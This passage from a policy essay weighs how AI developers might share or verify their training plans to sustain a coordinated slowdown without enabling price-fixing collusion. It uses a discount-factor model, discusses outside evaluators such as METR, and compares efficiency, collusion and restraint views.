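Developers who wanted to delay their models for profit could use disclosed training plans to agree on when to start training. They could then see whether anyone started early and respond before that developer released a model. Customers would gain much less from the plans. A company deciding whether to sign a year-long contract would want to know when a better model is coming, and a launch date is more useful for that than a training plan.

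Anthropic's November announcement was less risky than this example. It was public, it left out the size of the run, and "at least six weeks" left the exact date open. Anthropic also didn't make its delay conditional on other developers' delays. It would be much more worrying if five developers told each other the same things in private every month.

Public statements can still help firms coordinate by suggesting an obvious choice for all of them. Reindl points out that these cases are hard for competition authorities because the firms may never have agreed to share anything. The subscribers suing four AI developers accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. They object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, which they call a "shortcut" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

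### When restraint depends on sensitive information

Developers may need to share some information about their training plans, because a developer that will slow down only if its rivals do has to know whether they are still training. In September 2026, Bores and colleagues called on all frontier developers to negotiate a joint framework for the pace of development that third parties could verify.

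An outside evaluator could keep most details private. If METR inspected each developer's computing records once a month and reported only whether the developer had stayed within an agreed limit, rivals would learn nothing about its costs, customers or chips. But that yes-or-no report would be enough for developers to police a delay they had agreed on for profit.

Slower reports might help restraint more than they help collusion. In an earlier example, a developer that secretly broke a joint delay gained $5 billion a year while it was ahead, then lost $4 billion a year in the race that followed. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, developers who were delaying only to save money would still keep to the delay if a secret breach would be discovered within about five and a half months.

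Suppose that breaking the limit also creates a danger that costs each developer the equivalent of $2 billion a year. The gain from cheating falls to $3 billion a year and the later loss rises to $6 billion. The condition for the delay to last is now

0.9ᵀ ≥ 3 / (3 + 6),

which allows a lead of just over ten months. If a secret run would otherwise stay hidden for a year, a report that exposed it after eight months would be soon enough to sustain restraint among developers who feared the danger, but too late to sustain a delay purely for profit.

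In practice, no regulator could estimate these amounts well enough to choose the right interval. A developer could also do something dangerous during the eight months before anyone found out. If the danger were smaller or a secret lead more valuable, restraint would need faster reports, which might also be fast enough for collusion. Even developers who sincerely fear a disaster save money while they wait, so they may be tempted to wait longer than the danger justifies. Changing the format can therefore reduce the conflict between verification and competition but not remove it.

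An evaluator that works with several developers could also pass information between them. The OECD is concerned about intermediaries that combine information from rivals and then advise each one. METR would be doing this if it saw Anthropic's plans and then advised OpenAI on when to launch a model, even if the two companies never spoke. Publishing the same kind of finding about each developer's compliance would be safer. Developers' right to redact reports can keep commercial secrets from rivals, but it shouldn't let them hide a breach.

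### How each view would resolve the conflict

Supporters of the efficiency view would let developers exchange fixes and test methods freely but leave each one to choose its own pace. Developers can't verify restraint without some information about each other's conduct, which might justify more sharing under Caffarra and Kühn's procedure. But the benefits Caffarra and Kühn had in mind, such as lower storage costs, don't require firms to compete less. A slowdown is beneficial only because developers compete less on speed, so an authority would first have to decide whether that reduction in competition is good.

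On the collusion view, developers should send their training plans to the government and keep them from rivals. A legal speed limit would make this possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei's proposals for such a law also include resident evaluators. Developers would still have to trust the government to catch rivals that broke the limit. Bores and colleagues, who are legislators, expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, so they want the companies to start without waiting for a law.

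Supporters of the restraint view would accept some risk of collusion to reduce the risk of disaster. They would let an evaluator see developers' training plans and tell each developer whether the others were complying. To limit the harm to customers, someone other than the developers should decide when the slowdown ends.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the danger. In the earlier example, delaying a year for profit cost customers $12 billion more than it saved the developers. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the same delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.12 percentage points. People who take the danger seriously will probably think a year's delay could do that, but those who think the companies are exaggerating will see the $12 billion as harm done by a cartel.
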